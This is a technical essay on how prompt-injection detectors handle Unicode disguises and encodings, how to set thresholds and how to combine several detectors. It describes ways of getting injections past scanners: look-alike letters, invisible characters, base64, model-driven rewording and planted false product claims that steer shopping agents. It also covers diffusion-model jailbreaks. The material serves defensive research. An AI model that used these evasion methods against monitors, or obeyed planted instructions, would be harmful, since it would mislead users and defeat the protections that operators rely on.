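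Canonicalisation has to repeat the Unicode steps as well as the decoding. Decoding an HTML code may produce an invisible character that was not in the text before. NFKC can convert a fullwidth percent sign into an ordinary one, completing a URL code that the decoder had skipped.

The detector should score the text after each layer of decoding, because nobody knows in advance which version the model will act on. Decoding can also corrupt ordinary text. The word "document", for example, is valid base64 and decodes to six meaningless bytes. Those bytes are not valid UTF-8, the usual way of storing Unicode, so the pipeline can reject the result and keep the original word. A lesson on URL encoding is harder to handle, because its decoded examples are valid text but no longer show the encoding being taught.

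The pipeline also needs limits on the number of layers it decodes and the size of the text. Each layer of base64 makes a text about a third longer, so ten layers make it about 18 times as long. Compressed data, by contrast, can expand enormously when a program unpacks it. If an input exceeds either limit, the operator can pass it unread, which risks missing an attack, refuse it, which causes false alarms for people with unusual files, or send it to a check that uses more compute.

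### Normalising the input and normalising the training data

The most detailed measurements here come from Mady and colleagues, who studied a related problem, distinguishing AI-written text from human writing. In their study, an "attack" is an alteration that disguises AI text, and a false alarm is a human text that their detector flags. Their results concern English text, not prompts.

They trained one version of the detector on raw text and another on normalised text, then tested both on RAID, with and without normalising the input. RAID is a public benchmark whose organisers keep the labels of 672,000 texts secret. The table gives recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

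| Training text | Input text | All texts | Unaltered | Look-alike letters | Zero-width spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.5% | 95.3% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.5% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8% | 97.2% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.6% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |

Normalising the input made the detector as good on these two alterations as on unaltered text, however the researchers had trained it. They report in their abstract that recall on the two rose from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98%, but the before and after figures come from different models. For the model trained on normalised text, recall rose to 95.4%.

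Normalising the training data removed useful examples. RAID contains the same articles in many altered versions, and normalisation reversed three kinds of alteration, including extra spaces. Those versions became exact duplicates, which the researchers' software discarded. This reduced a sample of 1,892 texts to 1,223, a loss of 35.4%. The resulting detector had few disguised texts to learn from, and it failed almost completely on disguised text that had not been normalised.

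Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and three runs of one configuration with different random seeds spanned 10.68 points on this measure. All the versions in the table share one seed, which makes the comparison fairer, but the researchers could not say how much fairer. The two-point gap between the second and fourth rows is therefore weak evidence that raw training is better when the input is normalised. The drop in the first row is far too large to be due to chance.

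The researchers repeated all four combinations with 30 added measures of writing style, such as sentence length and punctuation. These lowered recall in every combination, but the pattern for normalisation was the same. Normalising the input raised overall recall by 11.9 points after training on normalised text and by 1.1 points after training on raw text.

Of the benchmark's twelve categories, one of which is unaltered text, only two benefit from normalisation. In nine others, it lowered recall slightly, by 0.09 to 0.24 points. With the detector trained on raw text, recall in the two that benefit rose by about 11 and 23 points. If these two are equally common, normalisation raises overall recall as long as they together make up more than about 1.4% of attacks, even if recall on all other attacks falls by the full 0.24 points.

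The effect also appeared in Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model and needs no training on labelled examples. Normalisation raised its AUROC from 0.604 to 0.875 on text with zero-width spaces and from 0.683 to 0.873 on text with look-alike letters, but barely changed it elsewhere.

Prompt-injection detectors also split text into tokens, so they probably benefit in the same way, though perhaps not by the same amount. A detector of AI writing can use the style of a whole article, whereas an injection may be only one sentence long.

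### Tests on prompts and product descriptions

Shire and Kim's set of altered attacks contains 405 held-out injections that use look-alike letters, invisible characters or digits in place of letters. The table compares recall on this set with recall on all the attacks in the ordinary test data, at a threshold of 0.5. For the first three detectors, which Shire and Kim trained themselves, the figures in the middle column are calculated from the published F1 scores and false-alarm rates.

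| Detector | All test attacks | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 97.6% | 96.5% |
| DistilBERT | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| DeBERTa | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 94.4% | 97.0% |
| ProtectAI-v2 | 85.8% | 90.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 42.0% | 48.4% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 36.9% | 32.3% |

Altering the characters did not generally help attacks get through. Three of the four released detectors caught a larger share of the altered attacks, possibly because strange characters are themselves a sign of an attack. But the two columns contain different attacks, so the altered ones may have been easier to recognise anyway. The researchers' own detectors were also trained on the same kinds of alteration, so these results measure how well the detectors handle familiar alterations, and new ones could be more effective.

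The set contains no harmless inputs, so it can't be used to measure how often altered characters cause false alarms. When Shire and Kim lowered ProtectAI-v2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.002, its recall on this set rose to 96.5%, while its false-alarm rate on hard negatives rose from 21.6% to 32.2%.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, examined a scanner for AI agents that shop and pay on a person's behalf. The scanner reads merchants' product descriptions, where a dishonest merchant could plant instructions. It looks for suspicious phrases, compares the text with harmless examples, and checks for combinations such as two email addresses near a payment verb. The table shows which disguises it detected without a separate decoding step.

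| Form of the instruction | Detected |
|---|---|
| Cyrillic or Greek look-alikes | Yes |
| Zero-width characters | Yes |
| Fullwidth Latin letters | Yes |
| HTML character codes | Yes |
| Six languages other than English | Yes |
| Code blocks | Yes |
| HTML or XML comments | Yes |
| Identifiers split across several fields | Partly |
| Base64 | No |
| URL encoding | No |

The published table has only ticks and gaps, so it doesn't show how many examples of each form the scanner caught or missed, or why it succeeded. A disguised sentence might trigger an alarm only because it looks unlike normal product text, and harmless text with unusual characters might trigger one for the same reason.

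Louck and colleagues propose adding decoders for base64 and URL encoding. They did not test nested encodings, such as compressed data inside base64. They say that catching these would require decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and rescanning it at every level, a possible extension whose effect they did not measure.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless shopping carts but flagged 6 of 50 more varied harmless texts (12%). Because the second sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.6% to 23.8%. Two of the six false alarms came from Hebrew policy text and two from code blocks, both of which the table lists as successes. Extending the scanner to another language or format can therefore add false alarms as well as detect more attacks.

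Neither study compares the same prompt-injection detector with and without canonicalisation on both attacks and harmless inputs. That comparison would show whether the extra attacks caught are worth the extra false alarms.

### What canonicalisation costs

NFC and NFKC keep accents, but Mady and colleagues delete them, which turns "résumé" into "resume", a different English word. The deletion does more damage in other languages because it removes every mark in the same Unicode category. Hindi would lose many of its vowel signs, the Japanese syllable "ga" would become "ka", and the Russian letter "й" would become "и".

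Deleting invisible characters also damages text in some writing systems. Persian uses a non-joiner inside many ordinary words to keep letters apart, and several South Asian scripts use joiners to control the shape of letters. Some emoji are simpler emoji linked by joiners. Mady and colleagues worked only with English and leave open whether their method would suit other scripts.

If only the detector reads the cleaned text, the harm is limited to detection errors, although these may fall mostly on people who write in particular languages. If the application also sends the cleaned text to the model, the model may answer the wrong question or return a corrupted document, but attackers can no longer exploit differences between the text the detector scans and the text the model receives. A reasonable compromise is to send the model an NFC version without the invisible characters that its users'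 languages don't need, and to apply the harsher steps only to the detector's copy.

The look-alike table could apply only to words that mix alphabets. This would leave ordinary Russian unchanged and still repair a "résumé" spelled with one Cyrillic letter. It would miss words made entirely of look-alikes, so an English-language service might prefer to convert every look-alike in the detector's copy of the text.

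Decoding also gives the detector more text that can trigger false alarms. Suppose 2% of harmless prompts contain something that decodes, such as a data file, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of those prompts only because of the decoded text. In the million-prompt example, this adds about 1,000 false alarms. Suppose also that the detector catches 90% of encoded attacks with decoding and none without it. At a cost ratio of 100, the extra catches outweigh the extra false alarms only if more than about 11 of the 1,000 attacks are encoded.

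Canonicalisation also removes evidence of concealment. Once the pipeline has cleaned "résumé", the detector receives the same text whether the word arrived in plain letters or with an invisible character in the middle. Few people insert such a character into an English word by accident, though text copied from a web page or a PDF may contain one.

### Scanning both versions

A pipeline can keep this evidence by scoring both the raw and the canonical text and recording what it changed. Useful records include the number of invisible characters it removed, whether a word mixed two alphabets, and how many layers of encoding it found.

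The likelihood ratio shows how much such a record should count. Suppose 4% of attacks and 0.5% of harmless prompts contain invisible characters, which gives a ratio of 8. Suppose also that the detector's score for the canonical text has a ratio of 5. With one attack per thousand prompts and a cost ratio of 100, a flag requires a ratio of about 10, so neither piece of evidence is enough on its own. If they are independent, their combined ratio is 40, well above the threshold.

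The value of this evidence depends on who uses the service. On a service popular in Iran, half of all harmless prompts might contain a non-joiner, so its presence would suggest that a prompt was harmless. Signs of encoding can mislead too. Shire and Kim left encoding-based patterns out of their rule for recognising instruction-like prompts because an audit showed that the patterns matched harmless text.

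The detector should score both the raw text and the canonical text. It may have learned to recognise the disguise in the raw text, as the results on altered attacks suggest, and the canonical text provides a fallback if it hasn't. Training on raw text with its disguised examples intact works best here, because the detector then learns from both disguised and plain text. Flagging a prompt when either score exceeds the threshold is simple, but each extra scan adds another chance of a false alarm.

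### Resetting the threshold

A threshold set before the pipeline changed may no longer give the intended false-alarm rate. The gains in Mady and colleagues' table already account for this, because RAID's organisers set a new threshold for each submitted system so that it flags the target share of human texts in each category of writing. An operator who added normalisation but kept the old threshold could get different results from those in the table.

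Their other tests show that a threshold can shift even when the scores on a dataset stay the same. One dataset consists of summaries, translations and paraphrases without any Unicode tricks. Normalising its text left the detector's AUROC and its recall at 1% false alarms unchanged to four decimal places. Yet balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on AI and human texts, was 84.79% with normalisation and 85.77% without it. This is probably because the researchers chose the threshold separately for each pipeline, using validation data that included altered texts.

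To reset a threshold, the operator should run harmless examples through the complete new pipeline. If the detector scores several versions of each prompt and any high score leads to a flag, the operator should use each prompt's highest score. The operator can then sort these scores and apply the method of Tong and colleagues, which needs at least 299 examples to cap the false-alarm rate at 1%.

A general sample may still contain too few of the prompts that the pipeline affects most. If 2% of harmless prompts contain encoded material, a sample of 299 would include about six such prompts. The operator should collect more of these, along with harmless prompts in each language the service supports, and measure the false-alarm rate for each group separately. The operator should repeat these checks whenever someone adds a decoder or updates the look-alike table.

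### Attacks with nothing to decode

Canonicalisation corrects a text's form but doesn't change its wording. The best version of Mady and colleagues' detector caught 97.0% of unaltered AI texts but only 89.6% of paraphrased ones. Without canonicalisation, it caught 88.9% of the paraphrases, so the step made almost no difference to them. Training an earlier version on additional paraphrases, with an objective that grouped texts of the same class together, did not solve the problem either, and it lowered overall recall from 97.65% to 95.88% at a 5% false-alarm rate.

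Louck and colleagues had language models repeatedly rewrite planted instructions to get them past their scanner. This worked for 79% of the instructions to alter a shopping cart and 17% of those to look up someone else's payment details. The rewriting changed the instructions' wording, so decoding would not have restored the originals.

Digits in place of letters are a borderline case for canonicalisation. A pipeline could convert a 1 back into an "i", but no Unicode rule supports this, and doing it everywhere would corrupt prices, dates and code. Canonicalisation may not expose an instruction split across several fields, because each field may already be in standard form and look harmless. The scanner would have to join the fields before scoring them.

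Some attacks contain no instruction. In one of Louck and colleagues' tests, a false claim in a product description that the cheaper item is no longer available leads the shopping agent to choose the more expensive one. The claim uses plain letters and could appear in an honest listing. The researchers' remedy is to make the agent ask for confirmation before it buys the more expensive of two matching products if the user has set no budget, a rule that doesn't depend on reading the claim correctly.

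## When one high score should override the rest

A pipeline that flags a prompt when either its raw or its canonical text scores high lets one score override the other. Some detectors apply the same rule to the pieces of a single document.

### Long documents

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied injections that lie dormant in a document until a later event, such as the user thanking the assistant. Their detector, DeFuse, works much like Google's selected probe. It moves a 15-word window along the document in steps of five words and uses the highest window score as the document's score. In 100-word documents, DeFuse worked equally well wherever the injection was.

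As with Google's probe, longer documents cause more false alarms. If each window has a false-alarm rate of p and the windows err independently, a document with N windows passes only if all N pass. The document's false-alarm rate is then

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A 2,000-word document with an added instruction has 402 windows. If p is 1%, the document's rate is 98%. To keep the document's rate at a chosen level α, the operator solves the formula for p:

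p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N).

With α = 1% and N = 402, p is about 0.000025, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows.

The windows are probably not independent, because neighbouring ones share 10 of their 15 words. If false alarms cluster in a few documents, fewer documents have any, so the true per-document rate is lower than the formula gives. Either way, the corrected level keeps that rate from exceeding N × p, about 1% here, though it may be stricter than necessary.

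The table shows how DeFuse performed on 500 harmless and 500 injected documents of each length, all cut from one collection of emails.

| Words | False alarms at a threshold of 0.5 | Recall with no false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.4% | 99.8% | 1.0000 |
| 100 | 30.6% | 99.2% | 0.9999 |
| 500 | 85.6% | 96.2% | 0.9996 |
| 1,000 | 98.4% | 95.4% | 0.9986 |
| 2,000 | 100.0% | 96.8% | 0.9978 |

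At a threshold of 0.5, DeFuse flagged every harmless 2,000-word document. With a threshold suited to that length, it could have caught 96.8% of the attacks without flagging any harmless documents, but this result is optimistic because the threshold was fitted to the test documents.

The formula describes the rise in false alarms well. For documents of 50 to 1,000 words, the measured rates all imply a false-alarm rate of about 2% per window. This doesn't prove that the windows are independent, because regular clusters of false alarms would produce the same curve with a higher rate per window.

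Length doesn't fully explain the differences in false alarms, though. Szczepaniak and colleagues set a threshold to flag 5% of harmless emails, then applied it to other kinds of text. It flagged 83.9% of government reports, whose median length was 6,690 words, and the researchers attribute such increases to the number of windows. But it also flagged 17.7% of web pages, compared with 5.8% of the test emails, although the two had almost the same median length. A few very long pages may explain some of that difference, and the rest probably comes from the text itself.

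A simple way to correct for length is to set the threshold on whole documents. The method of Tong and colleagues needs about 120,000 harmless windows, or roughly 300 documents of this length, to cap the false-alarm rate per window at 0.000025. The operator could instead set the threshold using the highest score from each of 299 such documents, which takes about the same amount of text and doesn't require the windows to be independent.

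Neither method works if the detector gives its top score to too many harmless inputs. When Szczepaniak and colleagues ran DeFuse on the outputs of an agent's tools, 4.5% of the harmless outputs scored at least 0.9999, so they could not reach their target of 1% false alarms. The nearest usable setting gave 0.10% false alarms, and the agent still carried out 25.8% of the attacks, compared with 34.3% without a detector. When they allowed 5% false alarms, the agent carried out 3.0% of the attacks.

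### Any detector or a majority

The same arithmetic applies when several detectors scan the same input. Three independent detectors might catch 80%, 70% and 60% of attacks and each flag 1% of harmless prompts. If the system flags a prompt whenever any of them does, an attack gets through only if all three miss it, so recall is 1 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 97.6%. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%. Requiring two of the three to agree gives a recall of 78.8% and a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

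The table applies these rates to a million prompts with 1,000 attacks.

| Rule | Misses | False alarms | Cost at ratio 100 | Cost at ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 200 | 9,990 | 29,990 | 209,990 |
| Any of the three | 24 | 29,671 | 32,071 | 53,671 |
| Two of the three | 212 | 298 | 21,498 | 212,298 |

Compared with "two of three", the "any" rule prevents 188 misses but adds about 29,400 false alarms, so it is better only if one miss does more harm than about 156 false alarms. If attacks were ten times as common, that threshold would be about 15. The "two of three" rule catches almost as many attacks as A alone, with 97% fewer false alarms. Real detectors seldom perform this well together, because their errors are not independent and some detectors catch very few attacks.

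### Ensembles on web pages

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested both rules on attacks against web-browsing agents. They ran five detectors on 991 malicious and 2,707 harmless pieces of text, and another five on 2,022 malicious and 948 harmless images. The best single detector in each group was a prompt asking GPT-4o to judge the input.

| Inputs | Rule | Recall | False-alarm rate |
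|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Best single detector | 27.7% | 0.11% |
| Text | Any of five | 30.8% | 1.70% |
| Text | Majority | 5.9% | 0.00% |
| Images | Best single detector | 38.1% | 0.21% |
| Images | Any of five | 49.8% | 13.82% |
| Images | Majority | 1.2% | 0.00% |

Under the "any" rule, the false-alarm rate rose fifteenfold for text and more than sixtyfold for images, although Liu and colleagues describe the increase as slight. The rate was close to the sum of the individual detectors' rates, which means the detectors mostly flagged different harmless inputs.

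Moving from the best text detector to the "any" rule added 3.1 percentage points of recall and 1.6 points of false alarms. The extra flags were only about twice as common among attacks as among harmless text, but the cost rule requires them to be about 10 times as common at a cost ratio of 100 and one attack per thousand. For images, the extra flags were more common among harmless inputs than among attacks. One of the text detectors caught no attacks but flagged a few harmless texts, so including it in an "any" rule could only add false alarms. An operator would do better to add only detectors that catch enough additional attacks to justify their additional false alarms.

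Weak detectors also hurt the majority rule. Two of the five text detectors caught no attacks, so the rule could flag an attack only if the other three all did. The low recall is therefore partly due to the choice of detectors and is weaker evidence about majority voting in general.

The "any" rule helped where the detectors caught different attacks. On 31 malicious emails and messages, its recall was 71.0%, compared with 54.8% for the best single detector.

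False alarms also accumulate across a page. Pages in one of the harmless sets averaged 6.7 text segments, and Liu and colleagues estimate that a false-alarm rate of 2.48% per segment becomes 15.5% per page if the errors are independent. Applying the "any" rule to both detectors and segments raises the chance of a false alarm at each step.

### Maximum, sum and learned weights

Counting votes ignores how high each score is. *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares rules that use the scores themselves. A diffusion language model starts with a response made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many steps. The researchers monitored one signal that measures how strongly the model leans towards refusing before it starts, and two that measure how fast its predictions change as it fills in the blanks.

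They allowed 10% false alarms in total and compared four rules:

- "Any" gives each signal a third of the allowance and flags a prompt if one of them exceeds its threshold.
- "Max-z" converts each signal to a z-score, its distance from the harmless average in standard deviations, and uses the largest.
- "Sum-z" adds the three z-scores.
- A logistic rule learns a weight for each signal from labelled examples.

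The table gives recall on two jailbreaks, PAD and DIJA, which insert fragments of text among the blanks. All rows except the last show the cases where the "any" rule did worst.

| Model and attack | Any | Max-z | Sum-z | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, PAD | 28.7% | 29.5% | 28.7% | 56.5% |
| LLaDA-8B, DIJA | 21.4% | 22.4% | 17.7% | 53.7% |
| LLaDA-1.5, DIJA | 9.8% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 29.8% |
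| Dream-7B, PAD | 91.2% | 91.2% | 84.1% | 78.0% |

Max-z was never worse than the "any" rule. The "any" rule splits the false-alarm allowance into thirds, which guarantees the 10% limit however the signals are related but leaves some of the allowance unused when they overlap. Its actual false-alarm rate was 8.7% to 9.3%, while max-z used the full 10%.

In Bach and colleagues' results, max-z removes the split but gains at most 2.5 points. This suggests that the split isn't the main cause of the gap between the signals' good AUROCs and their low recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, although they also attribute most of the gap to it. The logistic rule gains much more, probably for another reason. On LLaDA-8B, two of the three signals ranked most DIJA attacks below harmless prompts, with AUROCs of 0.17 and 0.28. A learned rule can treat a low value of such a signal as a sign of an attack, whereas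 adding it to a sum only obscures the signal that works.

On Dream-7B, one signal separated PAD attacks from harmless prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98, while the other two were no better than chance. Max-z kept the full benefit of the good signal. Adding the other two signals to it lowered recall by 7 points, and using the logistic rule's learned weights lowered it by 13. The logistic rule also needs examples of attacks, so its weights may suit the attacks in its training data better than new ones.

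*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* gives another reason to be cautious about learned combinations. It compared a semantic classifier alone with a learned mix of that classifier and other signals, using attacks and harmless prompts from sources left out of training. The mix had a higher macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts), 0.736 against 0.717. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the mix caught only 2.2% of attacks, while the classifier alone caught 18.7%.

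The same study tried giving handwritten rules a veto over the semantic classifier where the classifier's score was uncertain. The rules look for structural signs of an attack, such as attempts to cancel earlier instructions or imitate a system message. On both the ordinary test set and the set from new sources, every published figure for the veto version matched the classifier's own to four decimal places, so the veto probably changed few decisions, if any. A variant that let the rules raise uncertain scores improved macro-F1 by about 0.01.

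Restricting an override to uncertain cases removes much of its purpose. The detectors that Biswas tested gave many of the attacks they missed scores close to zero, so an override limited to middling scores would not apply to those attacks.

### The condition for an override

If one detector gives a high score and the others give low ones, the low scores count as evidence too. A silent detector with recall r and false-alarm rate f is silent on a share 1 − r of attacks and 1 − f of harmless prompts, so its silence has a likelihood ratio of

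(1 − r) / (1 − f).

Let L be the likelihood ratio of the high score. If the detectors are independent, the high score justifies a flag by itself when

L × (product of the silent detectors' ratios) > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π.

The right-hand side is the cost threshold, which is 9.99 at a cost ratio of 100 and one attack per thousand prompts. Silence from B has a likelihood ratio of 0.3 / 0.99, or about 0.30, and silence from C has one of about 0.40. Together they reduce the odds of an attack by a factor of about 8, so the high score must have a likelihood ratio of at least 82.

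An ordinary flag from A, with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, has a ratio of 80. If B and C don't flag the prompt, the ratio falls to about 9.8, just below the threshold. Now suppose A's very highest scores occur on 40% of attacks and 0.01% of harmless prompts. Their ratio is 4,000, which falls to about 490, still far above the threshold. The prompt has only about a 33% chance of being an attack, but the cost rule requires just 1%.

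The operator can give A two thresholds, so that the system flags a prompt if at least two detectors flag it or if A's score passes the higher threshold. In the million-prompt example, this rule misses 164 attacks and raises 396 false alarms. Its total cost is about 16,800, compared with 21,498 for "two of three" alone. Letting every flag from A override the other detectors would cost about 21,700.

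By the same condition, a flag from one detector at its ordinary threshold should override the others when the cost ratio is above about 102 for A, 175 for B and 272 for C. The "any" rule has a lower cost than "two of three" above 156, but between 102 and 272, letting only the stronger detectors override has a lower cost than either rule.

An operator also needs evidence that harmless prompts rarely score in the top range. With 40% recall, the top range passes the test only if its false-alarm rate is below about 0.49%. If 610 harmless prompts produce no false alarms, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below that limit, provided the prompts resemble real traffic. Confirming a rate of 0.01% would take almost 30,000 prompts, but the override doesn't need a rate that low.

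### When detectors make the same mistakes

Correlation between detectors can strengthen or weaken the case for an override. If C were a copy of B, its silence would add no evidence, so the combined ratio for silence would be 0.30 instead of 0.12. An ordinary flag from A would then reach about 24, enough to override B and C.

The opposite can happen if the same attacks are easy for all the detectors to catch. Suppose B and C catch 95% and 90% of the attacks that A scores in its top range. If neither flags a prompt, that is much stronger evidence that the prompt is harmless, and the 490 in the earlier example falls to about 20. The top range still passes, but by a much smaller margin.

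An operator can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often A gives a high score while the others don't flag the prompt, first among labelled attacks and then among harmless prompts. The ratio of those two rates replaces the whole left-hand side of the condition.

The absence of an alarm is also better evidence of safety for some kinds of attack than for others. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the five text detectors together caught only 1.4% of the text from malicious pop-ups, so when none of them flags a page, that is almost no evidence that the page is free of such pop-ups. GPT-4o caught 75.5% of the pop-ups in screenshots. A rule that required the text and image detectors to agree would discard nearly all of those detections.

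### Scores on different scales

A maximum rule makes sense only if the scores are comparable. Tests by Biswas and by Jacob and colleagues showed that one detector may need a threshold near 0 and another a threshold near 1 for the same false-alarm rate. If the rule took the largest raw score, the detector whose scores run highest would determine the result in almost every case.

DeFuse's scores on tool outputs show why a score close to 1 doesn't justify an override by itself. If 4.5% of harmless outputs score at least 0.9999, a score that high has a likelihood ratio of at most 1 / 0.045, or about 22, even if every attack receives it. If B and C didn't flag the output, the combined ratio would be less than 3.

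ai-tool-guard's *Injection Detection*, the documentation of a library that checks an agent's tool calls, describes a maximum rule with handwritten weights. Each suspicious pattern has a weight, and the highest weight among the matching patterns becomes the score. A phrase that tells a model to disregard its instructions scores up to 0.9, and a web address scores 0.4. Several weak matches don't add up, unlike the points in a web application firewall.

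By default, the library only logs calls that score 0.5 or more. For tools open to the public, such as a search tool, the documentation suggests blocking at 0.4. That setting would block any search containing a web address. The weights rank how suspicious the patterns look, but they don't record how often each pattern occurs in harmless calls, which the override condition depends on.

Munirathinam's open-source detector, prompt-shield, takes the highest confidence among its component detectors and adds a bonus when others agree. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), he says this method ignores how reliable each component is and counts related signals twice. He proposes weighting components by their past accuracy, but has not implemented this.

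A detector's past accuracy may not carry over to new kinds of input. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that on written documents, with false alarms limited to 1%, Prompt Guard 2 caught 52.7% of the dormant injections and a probe called PIShield caught 13.4%. On the outputs of an agent's tools, Prompt Guard 2 caught 17.6% and PIShield 56.6%. Weights based on the document results would have favoured the weaker detector on tool outputs.

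Whether one component's high score should override the rest depends as much on the harmless traffic as on the attacks. One of prompt-shield's components compares prompts with known attacks while allowing for synonyms. Adding it raised the number of attacks caught in one test from 1 to 14 out of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. On NotInject's harmless prompts, which contain trigger words, it raised false alarms from 0.9% to 3.8%. If all of an application's harmless prompts resembled NotInject's, the component's extra flags would have a likelihood ratio of only about 7. They would then fail the cost test even if we ignored the fact that the other components hadn't flagged those prompts.

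### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who learns how the scores combine will target the weakest part of the rule. If flagging a prompt takes two of three detectors, the attacker needs to evade only two, but if any one detector can flag it, the attacker has to evade them all.

In one test, Munirathinam used 20 attacks written to exploit a component that ignores short inputs. All 20 got past that component, but the full set of detectors caught every one. This supports the "any" rule against an attacker who targets a single detector, though these attacks were not designed to evade the full set. The synonym component's detections fell from 19 out of 20 to none when an attacker who knew how it worked targeted it.

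Liu and colleagues rewrote injected forum posts by hand to remove explicit instructions, and recall for the best text detector fell from 70.2% to 35.7%. With recall that much lower, the detector raises fewer alarms, and the lack of an alarm is weaker evidence that a post is safe.

The override condition can therefore still hold after a large loss of recall. Suppose attackers adapt until only 4% of attacks score in A's top range and B and C catch 35% and 30%. The likelihood ratio of a top-range score falls from 4,000 to 400, but the absence of flags from B and C now roughly halves the odds instead of dividing them by eight. The combined likelihood ratio is about 186, so the override is still justified whenever it fires. But it fires on far fewer attacks, so the operator would learn little about the attacks getting through from how often its alarms are correct.

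### The case for averaging

Averaging several scores, as in Anthropic's 55/45 combination, reduces the influence of any one detector's random error. Taking the maximum increases that influence because it selects whichever detector has made the largest upward error.

A common argument for letting one high score override the rest is that averaging dilutes a short attack. Suppose one of a document's 402 windows has a likelihood ratio of 10,000 and each of the others has a ratio of 0.5. The average of the logarithms of these ratios is negative, so a detector that used it would rate the document as safer than a typical one.

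But the objection applies to averaging logarithms, and not to every kind of average. If an attack is equally likely to be in any one of the windows, and the windows are otherwise independent, the document's likelihood ratio is the ordinary average of the windows' ratios:

L = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_N) / N.

In this example, the average is about 25, above the 9.99 threshold for a flag. One extreme window decides the result, but its ratio must be roughly N times the threshold. This requirement corrects for the document's length in much the same way as the stricter level per window.

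Combining scores across windows needs a different rule from combining scores across detectors, because windows contain different text, while detectors score the same text. A harmless paragraph on page one is almost no evidence about whether an instruction on page nine is an attack. A second detector's low score on that instruction is evidence against an attack, if the detector normally catches attacks of that kind.

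If the detectors are independent, adding the logarithms of their likelihood ratios combines their evidence exactly. A's top-range score contributes 8.3, while B and C, which did not flag the prompt, contribute −1.2 and −0.9. The sum is 6.2, well above 2.3, the logarithm of the cost threshold. The average is only 2.1, so a system that used it without lowering the threshold would let the prompt through. When the ratios are well measured, a sum already allows an extreme score to outweigh the others, so a separate override is mainly useful when the scores are too poorly calibrated to add.

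### Deliberately provoked false alarms

If one match is enough to block a document, anyone who can write in the document can get it blocked. Someone could edit a shared file, or post to a rival's product reviews or a support ticket, and include a sentence that resembles an injection. The detector would then stop an agent from reading the rest, even if the sentence would have had no effect on the model. None of the sources here reports such an attack, but their rules would allow it.

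The same could happen when an agent calls a tool. When ai-tool-guard is set to deny suspicious calls, it blocks them before checking the operator's own rules, even if one of them would allow the call. If a customer's message contains a trigger phrase and the agent copies the message into a call that files a complaint, the library would block the call.

The false-alarm rate measured on ordinary traffic doesn't limit this kind of damage. A vandal can take a pattern that occurs in one harmless document in 10,000 and put it in every document they can edit. A majority rule or an average offers some protection because the planted text has to raise several scores, but text written to look like an attack may well do that.

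Munirathinam gives agents decoy tools that have no legitimate use and treats any call to one as a confirmed attack. He puts the precision of this signal at 100% based on its design rather than a measurement, and an agent might still call a decoy by mistake. A call is still a good candidate for an override, because harmless tasks give an agent no reason to make one. The detector also assigns a confidence of 0.95 to any text that mentions a decoy's name. Anyone who knows the default names could use one to get a harmless document flagged, so a mention deserves much less weight than a call.

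Operators can limit the damage by choosing a milder response. ai-tool-guard can send a suspicious call to a person for approval, although an attacker could try to flood that person with requests. DeFuse identifies which window triggered the alarm, so an application could remove that passage and let the agent read the rest. Removal does little harm if the passage was planted to cause a false alarm, and it stops a real injection if the window covers the whole instruction.
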